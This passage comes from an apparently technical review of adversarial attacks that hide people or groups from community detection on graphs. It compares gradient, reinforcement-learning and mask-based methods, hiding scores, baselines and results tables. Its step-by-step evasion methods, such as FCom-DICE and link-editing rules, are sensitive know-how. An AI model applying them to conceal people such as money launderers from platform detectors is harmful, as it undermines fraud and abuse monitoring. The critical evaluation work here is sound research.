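| In the community | Yes | −1 to −0.5 | Delete the link |
| In the community | No | 0 to 0.5 | No change |
| Outside it | Yes | −0.5 to 0 | No change |
| Outside it | No | 0.5 to 1 | Add a link |

Silvestri and colleagues allow any of the target's links to change, but their loss leads to the same two kinds of change that DRL-Agent's rules permit, starting with the most important nodes. The detector influences the gradient only by supplying the original communities, so the gradient contains no information about whether the hiding is working. A useful control would be to make the changes in the order given by Ã − A, without gradient descent.

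∇-CMH uses the detector mainly to decide when to stop. It runs the detector again each time the target's links change and ends the attack as soon as the target is hidden, which can save part of the budget. Bernini and colleagues say their own agent continues until it reaches its goal, but Silvestri and colleagues say it makes every permitted change without checking the result. If ∇-CMH exceeds the budget before the target is hidden, it starts again from new random values, so it may get several attempts at each target.

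Stopping early may also explain why Silvestri and colleagues' method lost its clear lead when they judged the changed graphs with a different detector. They suspect that the method overfits to the detector it used. Since that detector barely affects the choice of links, the stopping rule is a likely cause. The attack ends at the first graph that hides the target from one detector, possibly by a narrow margin, so a slightly different detector may still find the target. An attacker who is unsure which detector the platform uses may do better to keep changing links until the budget runs out.

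### Masks for overlapping communities

*Cross-scale overlapping community hiding via constrained graph adversarial training* (2026) applies masks to overlapping community detection without adding proxies. It combines trainable layers with a masking mechanism in adversarial training, and aims to hide communities at several scales with one framework. The paper also presents the masks as a way to make the hiding process easier to interpret.

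The method adds a constraint called SAG-NE, which spreads out the representations of nodes in the same community, along with an approximation of their gradients, so that detectors have less similarity to use. Unlike a link budget, this constraint acts on the similarity between nodes, so comparing the method with others would still require knowing how many links it changes.

### Running times

Niu and colleagues measured how many hours the mask version of CD-ATTACK and a reinforcement-learning version each took to converge in training on an NVIDIA V100 graphics processor.

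| Graph | Nodes | Links | Reinforcement learning | Edit mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Flickr | 89,250 | 899,756 | 83.61 | 1.43 |

On Flickr, the mask took about an hour and a half and the reinforcement-learning version took three and a half days, about 58 times as long. The ratio on Citeseer is less certain because a time of 0.01 hours has only one significant digit. Niu and colleagues attribute the gap to the huge number of states and actions and to the many trials that reinforcement learning needs. They do not define convergence, and a looser or stricter definition could change the ratio considerably.

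∇-CMH and DRL-Agent work on one node at a time, so their times are much shorter. Silvestri and colleagues measured the average time to hide a node, with a budget about equal to the number of links per node. On the power grid network, with 6,594 links, ∇-CMH took 0.21 seconds and DRL-Agent took 0.55. On the Facebook network, with 217,662 links, ∇-CMH took 24 seconds and DRL-Agent took 128. Because these times are per target, they probably exclude the agent's training. If so, the full difference is larger for an attacker who wants to hide only a few people.

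The running time of ∇-CMH depends heavily on the detector. Silvestri and colleagues estimate that one run of Louvain takes time proportional to the number of links, while Walktrap, a detector based on random walks, takes time proportional to the number of links times the square of the number of nodes. Running Walktrap after every change would be impractical on a large network.

### Which methods work on a new graph

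| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Reuse on a new graph | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-S2V | The victim's predicted labels during training | Many trial attacks | Yes, without further queries | Finds no successful sequence to learn from |
| DRL-Agent | The whole graph and a detector it can run | Many trial attacks | Yes, though features may not carry over | Gets no credit for partial progress |
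| Proxy agent | As for DRL-Agent, plus the ability to create nodes | Thousands of detector runs | Not between graphs of different sizes | Training takes too long with a slow detector |
| 2025 edit mask | The whole graph and a surrogate with gradients | Repeated passes through the surrogate | No | Starting priorities decide which links change |
| ∇-CMH | The whole graph and a detector it can run | A detector run after each change | No | Stops too early to fool other detectors |

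The proxy agent is limited by its last layer, which has a separate output for every possible change. On the power grid network, with 4,941 nodes, each controlled node needs about 9,900 outputs and 630,000 weights. None of these outputs has a counterpart in a network with different nodes. Loi and colleagues show that their agent can deal with a detector it has not trained on, which is a different kind of reuse from applying it to another network.

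A constrained graph generator, as defined at the start, takes a graph as input, but a trained edit mask takes no input. The mask is a set of numbers, one for each candidate change in one graph, and a different graph has different candidates. Silvestri and colleagues call ∇-CMH a counterfactual graph generator, which fits the procedure as a whole because it accepts any graph. But the procedure starts from random values each time, so nothing learned from one graph carries over to the next. By the stricter definition, only the agents and the 2020 network are generators, and each of the two masks is a solution for one graph.

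Li and colleagues used the 2020 generator much like a mask. They trained it on the graph it was attacking and kept the changed graph as the result, although its weights could run on any graph with the same kind of features. This is enough for an attacker with one known network. Reusing trained weights is useful when the network keeps changing or when there are many networks to attack. Even then, at the speeds measured on Flickr, an agent that took 83.61 hours to train would have to attack at least 59 graphs of that size without retraining before it saved any time over fitting a new mask to each.

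## Scoring an attack and choosing what to compare it with

All of these methods produce a changed graph, and the tester then needs a number for how well that graph hides the targets. Li and colleagues and Niu and colleagues use two scores that Waniek and colleagues introduced along with DICE. M1 measures how widely the targets are spread over communities, and M2 measures how well they are mixed with other nodes:

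M1 = (c − 1) / ( (K − 1) × t )

M2 = u / ( N − |C⁺| )

K is the number of communities, and c is the number that contain at least one target. The largest number of targets in any one community is t, and u is the number of non-targets in the c communities. N − |C⁺| is the number of non-targets in the whole graph. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher means better hidden. (Waniek and colleagues' printed formula for M2 sums over all communities, which would always give 1. Their text implies the restriction to communities with a target, and the later papers state it.)

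### A worked example

Suppose a graph has 100 nodes, ten of them targets, and the detector finds four communities. The 90 non-targets are split 30, 20, 20 and 20. If all ten targets are in the first community, c is 1, so M1 is 0. M2 is 30/90, or 0.33. If one target moves to the second community, M1 becomes 1/(3 × 9), or 0.04, and M2 becomes 50/90, or 0.56. Spreading the targets 3, 3, 2 and 2 across the four communities gives an M1 of 3/(3 × 3), or 0.33, and an M2 of 1.

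| Targets in each community | M1 | M2 | Pairs of targets separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0% |
| 9, 1, 0, 0 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 20% |
| 5, 5, 0, 0 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 56% |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.14 | 1 | 53% |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 82% |

M2 rises sharply when a single target moves to another community, because it counts everyone in that community no matter how few targets are there. Moving four more targets to the same community does not raise M2 further. M2 reaches its maximum once three targets have moved to different communities, even though seven of the ten are still together. An attack can therefore get a high M2 by moving one target into each large community and leaving the rest where they were.

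M1 rewards an even spread, but the number of targets limits the score. Ten targets in four communities must leave at least three in one of them, so the best possible score in this example is 0.33. With at least as many targets as communities (|C⁺| ≥ K), M1 cannot exceed 1/⌈|C⁺|/K⌉. With fewer targets than communities, the limit is (|C⁺| − 1)/(K − 1), so two targets in a graph with ten communities score only 0.11 even when the attack has separated them completely. Waniek and colleagues write that M1 is 1 when every target is in a separate community, but this also requires every community to contain a target.

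Manatova and colleagues report that M1 never rose above about 0.175 in their experiments with DICE, and that other studies also found low values. The cap on M1 may partly explain these low scores. Their artificial graphs have 1,000 nodes in 25, 18 or 12 communities, depending on the minimum community size. If the detector returns the same number of communities, the highest possible M1 for a community of average size is 0.5, 0.25 or 0.14, respectively. Dividing M1 by its cap would make scores for different target sets easier to compare.

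The last column of the table gives the share of the 45 pairs of targets that end up in different communities. This share is not part of M1 or M2, but it is easy to compute and close to what Li and colleagues say their attacker wants. The split 5, 5, 0, 0 separates slightly more pairs than 7, 1, 1, 1, although 7, 1, 1, 1 scores better on both M1 and M2.

### A score above the maximum

Li and colleagues drew their 100 targets from ten communities found by Infomap, taking the five nodes with the most links and five random others from each. If the targets form one set and K = 10, at least one community must contain ten or more of them, so M1 cannot exceed 10% in a single run or in an average over five runs. Yet they report 13.72% for their own method on the smaller coauthor network.

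The scores must therefore refer to smaller sets, which the paper does not specify. With ten communities, only sets of 3 to 70 targets can reach 13.72%. The obvious guess is ten sets of ten targets, one for each Infomap community, with the scores averaged. In a set of that size, an even spread over four communities gives 11%, so 13.72% would mean the targets were substantially hidden.

Niu and colleagues select their targets on this network in the same way and do not explain the grouping either. Their M1 scores are all below 10%, so the cap alone does not rule out a single set. But their scores for the unchanged coauthor network, 3.61% for M1 and 34.11% for M2, fit a single set badly. If K is again 10, a set of 100 can reach an M1 of 3.61% only by occupying at least seven communities. An M2 of 34.11% would then mean that the communities without targets, three at most, held about two thirds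 of the non-targets. That is unlikely if the targets were drawn from every part of the network and the loss favours communities of equal size.

The grouping affects the task being tested as well as the size of the scores. The money-laundering example describes hiding ten people who share a community. Hiding 100 people from ten communities as one set is a strange task, since most of them never shared a community. A tester who wants to reproduce the 2020 result has to choose the grouping first, and should publish the list of sets along with the scores.

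### Scores for one node, for labels and for the whole graph

M1 and M2 are of no use for a single target, because M1 is always 0 and M2 depends only on the size of the target's community. Silvestri and colleagues instead report a success rate, the share of targets whose old and new communities have a similarity of at most τ. This rate cannot be interpreted without knowing τ, which has a large effect on it. On a network of Wikipedia votes, with a budget of about three changes, random changes hid 44.8% of targets at τ = 0.3 and 91.0% at τ = 0.8.

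Silvestri and colleagues also measure side effects by the NMI between the groupings before and after the attack, and combine it with the success rate in a harmonic mean:

2 × SR × NMI / (SR + NMI).

An attack that hides 80% of its targets with an NMI of 0.6 scores 0.69, and so does one that hides 60% with an NMI of 0.8. Someone who needs to hide would prefer the first, and a platform that wants stable communities would prefer the second, so reporting the two numbers separately is more informative.

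Attacks on node labels are usually scored by the misclassification rate, the share of targets that the model gets wrong after the attack. Ngo and colleagues choose only targets that the model classified correctly on the clean graph, so in evasion the rate starts at zero. Their printed algorithm assigns a 1 to correct predictions, which would count failed attacks, but their text describes the opposite. In poisoning, the predicted label of a target near the boundary between two classes may change after retraining even if no link has changed. Retraining on the clean graph and counting these changes would show how much of a poisoning rate the attack caused.

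*Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) also reports the average number of links an attack needs per target. Each attack may change up to 20 links, and a failure counts as 20, which makes the average ambiguous. A method that succeeds with two links on half the targets and fails on the rest averages 11, the same as a method that needs 11 links for every target and never fails.

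Other studies score the damage to the whole grouping, often by how far modularity falls. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unnoticeable Community Deception via Multi-objective Optimization*, show how this can go wrong. They built a 200-node graph with five fully linked communities of 100, 50, 25, 15 and 10 nodes, joined in a chain by single links, then rebuilt it with some communities merged or split.

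| Change | Modularity | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.405 | 1 |
| Merge the two largest communities | 0.075 | 0.512 |
| Split the largest in half | 0.728 | 0.688 |
| Split the smallest in half | 0.401 | 0.983 |

Splitting the largest community separates 50 people from 50 others, yet modularity rises sharply because it tends to be higher when communities are similar in size. These changes are extreme (the split requires deleting about 2,500 links), but they show that modularity can move in either direction when an attack succeeds. Fang and colleagues instead use the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well two groupings agree on whether each pair of nodes belongs together, corrected for chance agreement. A lower value means more disruption.

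The index suits an attacker who wants to disrupt detection in general, but it poorly measures whether particular people are hidden. Splitting the smallest community barely lowers the index, even though the split affects that community's ten members as completely as splitting the largest community affects its 100.

None of these scores measures whether the targets can still reach one another. Fionda and Pirrò (2016), in *From Community Detection to Community Deception*, include this in a deception score, which they compute before and after the attack. The score is 0 if the detector returns the group as a community and approaches 1 if the members are spread over large communities but still connected. In their karate club example, a set of changes that cut one member of the six-person group off from the others scored 0.307, while another set that kept everyone connected scored 0.436.

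### Three simple baselines

An attack's score means little without a simpler method's score on the same task. Li and colleagues compare their generator with three simpler methods: DICE, a modularity-based attack (MBA) and a random target attack (RTA).

Manatova and colleagues define DICE with a deletion share p. Given a budget of b link changes, it deletes b × p random links inside the group, rounded down, and uses the rest of the budget to add random links to outsiders. If the group has too few internal links, their version deletes all of them and leaves part of the budget unused. The share is usually one half, but in their tests a higher share generally hid the group better, so an untuned DICE may be a weak baseline.

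Li and colleagues instead describe the first step as deleting links "incident to" the target set. Read literally, this includes links from targets to outsiders, and deleting those can make a group easier to find. Chen and colleagues' version for a single target node deletes half of the node's links, or a number equal to half the budget if that is smaller, and then links the node to random nodes of other classes.

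MBA comes from Fionda and Pirrò. It repeats three steps until the budget runs out:

1. Find the best deletion. This is a link inside a community that contains group members, and the community should have the lowest total degree available.
2. Find the best addition. This joins a member to someone in another community, and the two communities should have the highest combined degree available.
3. Calculate how much each change would lower the modularity of the current grouping, and make the change with the larger effect.

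Fionda and Pirrò prove that the loss depends only on the communities involved, so the algorithm picks the nodes within them at random. Niu and colleagues describe MBA simply as random deletions inside communities and random additions between them. Without the comparison in step 3, MBA would be close to DICE.

On the six-node graph, with the left triangle as the group, adding c–e lowers the modularity of the two triangles from 0.357 to 0.250, while deleting a–c lowers it only to 0.319, so MBA adds a link. For the second change, another addition lowers modularity to 0.167 and a deletion inside the left triangle lowers it to 0.204, so MBA adds again. But even if both new links go to c, keeping c in the left group still gives a modularity of 0.167, compared with 0.123 for moving it to the right. Adding c–e and deleting a–c, as in the earlier example, lowers modularity less, to 0.204, but comes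 closer to hiding c because keeping c and moving it then score almost the same.

RTA draws a random node at each step. If the node has a link to a target, RTA deletes one such link; otherwise it adds a link between the node and a random target. In a sparse graph, almost every step adds a link. Ten target authors with an average number of links in the smaller coauthor network have at most about 107 neighbours among 5,304 nodes, so about 98% of the steps would be additions. RTA is therefore a poor control for a generator that only deletes links, and random deletions near the targets would be a better one. For node classification, Ngo and colleagues propose a low-compute baseline that chooses links by degree and features.

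### A checklist for the comparison

Ngo and colleagues say that a sound evaluation of attacks on labels needs a properly tuned victim model, several random data splits with the spread of results reported, different kinds of targets, and victim models both with and without defences. Most of this also applies to community detection. Anyone running a test or reading about one can check the following points.

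1. The clean score. Li and colleagues leave it out on the grounds that all the attacks start from the same graph. This is enough to rank the attacks but not to tell how much hiding any of them caused. Niu and colleagues include it, and on a network of Amazon products DICE's M1 of 6.91% turns out to be exactly the clean score. If the detector has a random element, the tester should also run it repeatedly on the clean graph, since some targets may change community without any attack.

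2. The same budget for every method, and the same permitted changes. Li and colleagues allow ten changes for 100 targets, whereas Niu and colleagues allow as many changes as there are targets, so scores from the two papers are not comparable even on the same network. New accounts, repeated attempts and access to the detector are also advantages that a link count misses.

3. Repeated runs, with their spread. Niu and colleagues, like Li and colleagues before them, average five runs without giving the spread. Manatova and colleagues repeat each experiment 50 times and show the standard deviation; with equal variation between runs, their averages are about three times as precise as an average of five. It also matters what a margin of error covers. The ones in Silvestri and colleagues' table of success rates match the standard 95% formula for a share of 223 independent targets. But the targets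 come from only three communities, and one shift in the grouping can hide many of them at once. This may be why, at τ = 0.8, the success of random changes fell from 91.0% to 75.3% when the budget doubled, a drop well outside the stated margins of 3.8 and 5.7 points.

4. Several detectors. At least one should differ from the surrogate in both its design and the measure it optimises. Silvestri and colleagues choose their changes with a greedy modularity method and then also test them on Louvain, which uses modularity too, and on Walktrap, which does not. Ngo and colleagues tune each victim on clean data before the attack, so that a badly trained model does not pass for a vulnerable one. In community detection, checking the community sizes on the clean graph serves the same purpose.

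5. A varied choice of targets, with results for each kind. In the 2018 tests by Chen and colleagues, Nettack made a GCN misclassify 83% of randomly chosen political blogs when it could change 20 links, but only 10% of the 40 blogs with the most links. An average over both would mostly reflect how many of each the tester had picked. Ngo and colleagues use five groups of ten: the nodes with the highest and lowest degrees, those the model classifies with the largest and smallest margins, and random ones. The margin is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other. Silvestri and colleagues vary the community instead, choosing three that are about 30%, 50% and 80% as large as the biggest.

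6. The distance from the original graph. The number of changed links is the minimum. Fang and colleagues point out that deleting one link can leave a node with no links at all, which anyone inspecting the graph would notice, so the tester should count isolated nodes as well. Manatova and colleagues apply Nettack's degree test to their changed graphs and compare the overall community structure before and after. For attacks that also edit features, they test whether the new features still look like draws from the original distribution. In artificial graphs of 1,000 nodes with very distinct features, changing the features of 21 to 30 nodes was enough for the test to notice in about half the runs. Their link budget does not count those feature changes, so a comparison with plain DICE at an equal number of links gives the feature-aware method something extra.

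## Results against community detection

Li and colleagues tested the 2020 generator on four networks. Two come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers, and link authors who have written together. The other two come from the Chinese company Tencent and link users who have transacted with each other. The attacker could change ten links to hide 100 targets, and the detector under attack had the same design as the surrogate. Each score is an average over five runs. In the table, "simple" means the highest score among DICE, MBA and RTA.

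| Network | Nodes | Links | M1, simple | M1, generator | M2, simple | M2, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP-medium | 5,304 | 28,464 | 7.33% | 13.72% | 44.88% | 52.00% |
| Finance-medium | 5,206 | 5,494 | 3.25% | 3.32% | 53.55% | 63.00% |
| DBLP-large | 20,814 | 119,854 | 7.04% | 8.11% | 53.67% | 57.62% |
| Finance-large | 20,121 | 23,732 | 3.66% | 4.14% | 72.11% | 87.33% |

The generator has the best score in every column, but its margins vary widely. On DBLP-medium, its M1 is almost twice that of MBA, the best simple method there. On Finance-medium, its M1 is only 0.07 points higher than that of DICE, a difference that is hard to interpret without the spread of the five runs. Its lead in M2 on the payment networks is clearer, at 9 and 15 points. A much higher M2 with almost the same M1 would be consistent with an attack that moves a few targets into large communities and leaves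 the rest together.

The DBLP-medium result is surprising because the attack changed so little. Ten changes amount to 0.035% of the links and touch at most 20 nodes, so at least 80 of the 100 targets kept all their own links. The generator may have found links that influence many nodes. But a detector can also group the same graph differently when it is trained from different random starting weights, and some targets may have separated for that reason alone. Scores for the unchanged graph would help distinguish these explanations, but Li and colleagues do not report any.

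They also varied the budget on DBLP-medium from 2 to 20 changes. Both scores rose quickly up to ten changes and then levelled off. This may have more to do with the generator than with the detector relying on only a few links, because the later edit mask of Niu and colleagues kept improving as its budget rose from 10 to 60 on a coauthor network of the same size.

The earlier example of two researchers separated by deleting a link between two other authors comes from a 24-node part of DBLP-medium. The deletion made the detector split the 24 nodes into two groups, with Geoffrey Hinton in one and Sumit Chopra in the other. DICE and RTA could not have made this change, because in these tests they alter only a target's own links. The deleted link may have been one of the few connecting the two groups, so a detector without a neural network might split them too.

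### Transfer to two other learned detectors

Li and colleagues then trained two different detectors, neither of them a GNN, on the changed graphs. The first uses Node2vec to represent each node as a list of numbers, then K-means to group similar lists. The second, ComE, learns the lists and the communities together.

| Detector | Network | M1, simple | M1, generator | M2, simple | M2, generator |
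|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node2vec and K-means | DBLP-medium | 3.05% | 4.04% | 21.11% | 21.77% |
| Node2vec and K-means | Finance-medium | 14.44% | 13.89% | 23.70% | 33.34% |
| ComE | DBLP-medium | 3.14% | 5.56% | 5.33% | 7.33% |
| ComE | Finance-medium | 10.00% | 5.56% | 45.00% | 65.00% |

The generator leads in six of the eight comparisons. MBA has the higher M1 on Finance-medium with both detectors, and with ComE its score is almost twice the generator's. Li and colleagues conclude that the normalised cut is a good enough substitute for the measures other models use. The table supports this more strongly for the coauthor network, where the generator leads on both scores with both detectors, than for the payment network.

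The scores themselves are harder to interpret than the ranking of the attacks. On DBLP-medium, the generator's M2 falls from 52% against a detector with the surrogate's design to 22% against Node2vec and 7% against ComE. These two detectors may still find most of the targets' groups, or they may divide the network into communities of very different sizes, which would change M2 even before an attack. Telling these explanations apart requires scores from before the attack. Li and colleagues describe all four attacks as effective against these detectors, but supporting that claim requires the same scores.

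### The 2025 results, with clean scores

Niu and colleagues made the missing comparison, testing the edit mask on six graphs with a budget equal to the number of targets. They compared it with the three simple methods and three others: ProHiCo, which picks links greedily; DRL-Agent; and a reinforcement-learning version of CD-ATTACK, for which they cite the 2020 paper. In the table, "best rival" means the highest score among these six methods.

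| Graph | M1, clean | M1, best rival | M1, edit mask | M2, clean | M2, best rival | M2, edit mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP | 3.61% | 5.31% | 6.06% | 34.11% | 39.73% | 44.89% |
| Cora | 3.25% | 3.45% | 3.82% | 53.55% | 60.12% | 64.52% |
| Photos | 6.91% | 7.73% | 8.11% | 50.77% | 56.35% | 57.62% |
| Citeseer | 5.37% | 5.75% | 6.33% | 58.32% | 61.47% | 63.72% |
| Flickr | 4.63% | 6.24% | 7.18% | 47.35% | 50.21% | 54.16% |
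| OGBN-Arxiv | 3.88% | 4.40% | 5.73% | 43.97% | 49.33% | 56.56% |

On DBLP the attack raises M1 by about two thirds, from 3.61% to 6.06%, and M2 from 34.11% to 44.89%. DRL-Agent, the next-best method on M1, raises it about 70% as much. On Citeseer the mask raises M1 by less than a fifth.

Even the rise on DBLP may reflect only a few people changing community. Suppose a detector finds ten communities and splits ten targets 7, 2 and 1 among three of them. M1 is then 2/(9 × 7), or 3.2%. If one target moves from the largest group to a fourth community, the split becomes 6, 2, 1 and 1, and M1 rises to 5.6%. A rise of the size seen on DBLP can therefore leave most of a group together. The published averages do not show whether this happened, because they do not give the number of targets in each community.

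The 2020 figure of 13.72% looks less reliable after these tests. The 2025 DBLP network has exactly as many nodes, links and features as DBLP-medium, and Niu and colleagues select its 100 targets in the same way. Yet the reinforcement-learning version of CD-ATTACK reaches an M1 of only 5.02%, even with a budget of 100 changes instead of ten. DICE, MBA and RTA also score lower than they did in 2020. Differences in how the papers group the targets or restrict the changes could explain part of the drop. But no attack in the 2025 tables exceeds 8.36% on DBLP, even with the widest choice of links, so 13.72% is better treated as a historical result than as a benchmark.

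### How far from the target the attacker can reach

The main comparison covers attackers who can change links only within one step of a target. Niu and colleagues repeated the DBLP test with limits of two and three steps. Each cell gives M1, then M2.

| Method | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 4.23%, 36.22% | 4.63%, 39.32% | 5.41%, 42.77% |
| DRL-Agent | 5.31%, 39.28% | 6.33%, 52.25% | 7.38%, 56.15% |
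| Edit mask | 6.06%, 44.89% | 7.21%, 58.64% | 8.36%, 63.42% |

The edit mask does best at every neighbourhood width, but DRL-Agent with two steps beats the mask with one step on both scores, so width can matter as much as the choice of method. For the mask, a second step adds 13.75 points of M2, more than the 10.78 points it gains over the clean graph with one step. If a paper tested its own method with a slightly wider neighbourhood than its rivals, that difference alone could produce a convincing lead.

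### Louvain and Leiden

Niu and colleagues ran two classical detectors, Louvain and Leiden, on the DBLP graph. Both search for good groupings without a neural network or node features, so this test bears most directly on whether the weakness lies in GNNs.

| Detector | M1, clean | M1, attacked | M2, clean | M2, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN surrogate | 3.61% | 6.06% | 34.11% | 44.89% |
| Louvain | 4.02% | 5.86% | 37.45% | 45.19% |
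| Leiden | 4.21% | 5.63% | 37.18% | 45.42% |

M2 rises about three quarters as much for the classical detectors as for the surrogate. M1 rises 75% as much with Louvain and 58% as much with Leiden. Most of the effect therefore carries over to detectors that share neither the surrogate's architecture nor its features. The most likely explanation is that the attack weakens the groups themselves, which makes them harder to find for any method that looks for dense groups. The rest of the effect may be due to a weakness of the GNN, or just to the attack tuning its changes to that model.

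The test covers one network and includes no rival attacks, so it does not show whether the mask beats DICE against Louvain. The two classical detectors also choose their own number of communities. Because M1 depends on that number, comparing a detector's clean and attacked scores is safer than comparing scores between detectors.

Niu and colleagues also demonstrate their attack on an image of a traffic sign. They treat the pixels as nodes, link nearby pixels of similar colour, and divide the resulting graph into segments. After the attack, the segmented number appears as 6 instead of 5. The attack changes links between pixels directly, whereas someone tampering with a real sign can only change its colours. Changing one pixel could affect several links at once, so the demonstration does not show that the sign itself is easy to attack.

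### Matching entries in the two papers

Some scores in the 2025 tables are identical to 2020 scores for different networks. The clearest case involves Photos, a network of 7,650 Amazon products, and DBLP-large, a network of 20,814 authors. Each cell gives M1, then M2.

| Method | DBLP-large, 2020 | Photos, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DICE | 6.91%, 50.77% | 6.91%, 50.77% |
| MBA | 7.04%, 53.67% | 7.04%, 53.67% |
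| RTA | 6.25%, 44.66% | 7.15%, 52.30% |
| CD-ATTACK | 8.11%, 57.62% | 8.11%, 57.62% |

Six of the eight numbers match to two decimals, although CD-ATTACK was a sampling generator in the first paper and an edit mask in the second. The clean Photos graph also scores 6.91% and 50.77%. On Cora, the clean graph and DICE have the same scores, 3.25% and 53.55%, which are also DICE's scores on Finance-medium in 2020.

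DICE could match the clean score on one graph if its changes happened to move no targets, but that would not explain a match with another network. Neither Li and colleagues nor Niu and colleagues explain the repeated entries, and the tables alone do not show how they arose or which, if any, are wrong. Until someone reruns these tests, it is safer to base conclusions on the other four graphs.

### Hiding one node from classical detectors

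Silvestri and colleagues tested ∇-CMH and DRL-Agent only on classical detectors. Both methods used the greedy modularity detector to select changes, so the columns for Louvain and Walktrap measure transfer. The table gives success rates in percent at τ = 0.5, with the published margins of error. The budget, about equal to the number of links per node, was two changes in the power grid, 34 in the Facebook network and three in the others.

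| Network | Greedy, ∇-CMH | Greedy, DRL-Agent | Louvain, ∇-CMH | Louvain, DRL-Agent | Walktrap, ∇-CMH | Walktrap, DRL-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karate club | 91.2 ± 9.5 | 61.8 ± 16.3 | 47.6 ± 21.4 | 42.9 ± 21.2 | 52.4 ± 21.4 | 57.1 ± 21.2 |
| Words | 95.1 ± 6.6 | 61.0 ± 14.9 | 65.7 ± 15.7 | 57.1 ± 16.4 | 62.7 ± 11.6 | 55.2 ± 11.9 |
| Wikipedia votes | 79.8 ± 5.3 | 58.7 ± 6.5 | 36.5 ± 5.9 | 33.3 ± 5.8 | 36.5 ± 6.3 | 50.0 ± 6.6 |
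| Power grid | 85.4 ± 4.2 | 47.0 ± 6.0 | 45.5 ± 6.1 | 56.9 ± 6.1 | 46.4 ± 5.7 | 40.0 ± 5.6 |
| Facebook | 68.3 ± 5.4 | 34.2 ± 5.5 | 25.3 ± 4.9 | 36.3 ± 5.4 | 35.4 ± 5.9 | 38.2 ± 6.0 |

When the detector stays the same, ∇-CMH leads by 21 to 38 points and the intervals never overlap. With an unfamiliar detector, ∇-CMH has no lead outside the margins of error, and DRL-Agent is clearly ahead on the Wikipedia votes with Walktrap (50.0% against 36.5%) and on Facebook with Louvain (36.3% against 25.3%). The published margins are probably too narrow because the targets are not independent.

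The results for different budgets are consistent with the suspicion that ∇-CMH stops too early to fool other detectors. On the Wikipedia votes with a budget of one change, neither method can stop early and still succeed, and the two do about equally well against Walktrap, at 23.0% and 23.4%. With a budget of three, ∇-CMH uses 2.1 changes on average in its successful attacks, and DRL-Agent does better. On Facebook, its successful attacks use only 17.4 of the 34 permitted changes.

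Simple rules sometimes do better than either method. In the power grid with four changes, always picking the node with the most links hides 98.1% of targets from the greedy detector, against 86.2% for ∇-CMH. With two changes, random choices hide 66.0% of targets from the greedy detector and 65.1% from Louvain, more than DRL-Agent in both cases. Nodes in the power grid have fewer than three links on average, so one or two new links to distant parts of the network can easily move a node into another community. Extra nodes alone did about as well as DRL-Agent elsewhere in the tests by Loi and colleagues, but did worse on the power grid.

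These results show that a single node's membership is fragile under several common definitions of a community. Some of that fragility may exist without an attacker, because Louvain is partly random and can place a node differently on each run. Silvestri and colleagues report no reruns on the unchanged graphs, so the size of this effect is unknown. None of the detectors is a GNN, so the results don't measure how vulnerable GNNs are to these attacks.

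### Which communities are hard to hide

The experiments so far used existing networks, which makes it difficult to say why one is easier to attack than another. Manatova, Moriano and Camp (2026), in *Community Concealment from Unsupervised Graph Learning-Based Clustering*, built artificial graphs so that they could control the causes of this difference. They tried to hide whole communities from DMoN, the GNN-based detector trained on modularity, and repeated each experiment 50 times.

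Each graph has 1,000 nodes with an average of 25 links each. A mixing parameter μ sets the share of a node's links that leave its community, from 0.01 to 0.5. Every node has 32 features, drawn at random around the average of its community. The parameter σ_c sets how far apart those averages lie. It ranges from 0.01, where the features of different communities overlap almost completely, to 5, where they are very distinct. The budget ranges from 1% to 100% of the number of links inside the target community.

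DICE hid communities best when they had many outside links and features similar to those of other communities, and least well when they had distinct features and few outside links. To rank the possible causes, Manatova and colleagues trained a model to predict M1 and M2 from nine properties of the community before the attack. They then used SHAP, which splits each prediction into contributions from the inputs.

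| Property of the community | Share of importance for M1 | Share of importance for M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of outside links to inside links | 48.7% | 45.2% |
| Distance from other communities in features | 37.3% | 33.4% |
| The seven other properties together | 14.0% | 21.3% |

The first two properties account for 86% of the importance for M1 and 79% for M2. These percentages apply only to the variation the model explains, which is 55% of the total for M1 and 69% for M2. The budget is not among the nine properties, so it probably accounts for some of the unexplained variation. The ranking also depends on the experiment's design. μ and σ_c varied widely while the average degree stayed at 25, so a property such as degree had less chance to affect the results.

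A second reason for caution is that a community with many outside links and ordinary features is hard to detect even without an attack, so a high score may partly mean that DMoN never found it. The rate at which scores rise with the budget is a better measure of what the attack adds. That rate mostly falls as features become more distinct, which supports the original finding. As outside links increase (higher μ), the rate averaged over all feature settings keeps rising for M1, but for M2 it peaks at μ = 0.3 and then declines slightly.

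The link ratio could matter for any detector that looks for dense groups. Distinct features can only help a detector that reads features, so their effect is more specific to GNNs. Manatova and colleagues did not test a detector that uses only links on the same graphs, so they did not measure how much of the difficulty is due to the GNN.

### Deleting links or adding them

The advantage that Manatova and colleagues found for a higher deletion share in DICE was strongest with high mixing and overlapping features.

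A short calculation suggests when deletions should do more than additions. Let L be the number of links inside the community and E the number that leave it. The share of the members' link ends that belong to inside links is

2L / (2L + E).

Deleting one link inside the community lowers this share by about 2E/(2L + E)², and adding one outside link lowers it by about 2L/(2L + E)². A deletion therefore lowers the share more only if the community has more outside links (E) than inside links (L). In these artificial graphs, this happens when μ is above one third. In the six-node graph, adding a link has the larger effect. The left triangle has three inside links and one outside link, so its inside share starts at 6/7, or 86%. Deleting a–c lowers it to 80%, while adding c–e lowers it to 75%.

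For well-separated communities, deletions may do better because the published comparison includes very large budgets. A typical community of 40 nodes at μ = 0.1 has about 450 inside links and 100 outside links. By the same calculation, deletions overtake additions only after the attacker has changed about 350 links. The comparison averages over all budgets up to 100%, and at 100% an attacker who only deletes has removed every link inside the community. Someone with a budget of ten or twenty changes should test both options rather than assume deletions are better.

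### FCom-DICE: changing features as well as links

Manatova and colleagues used their findings to design FCom-DICE, which attacks both sources of evidence. It deletes random links inside the community, as DICE does, but handles additions differently:

1. Pick a random member of the target community.
2. Find the outside community whose average features are closest to that member's.
3. Link the member to a random node in that community.
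4. Replace the member's features with the outside community's average.

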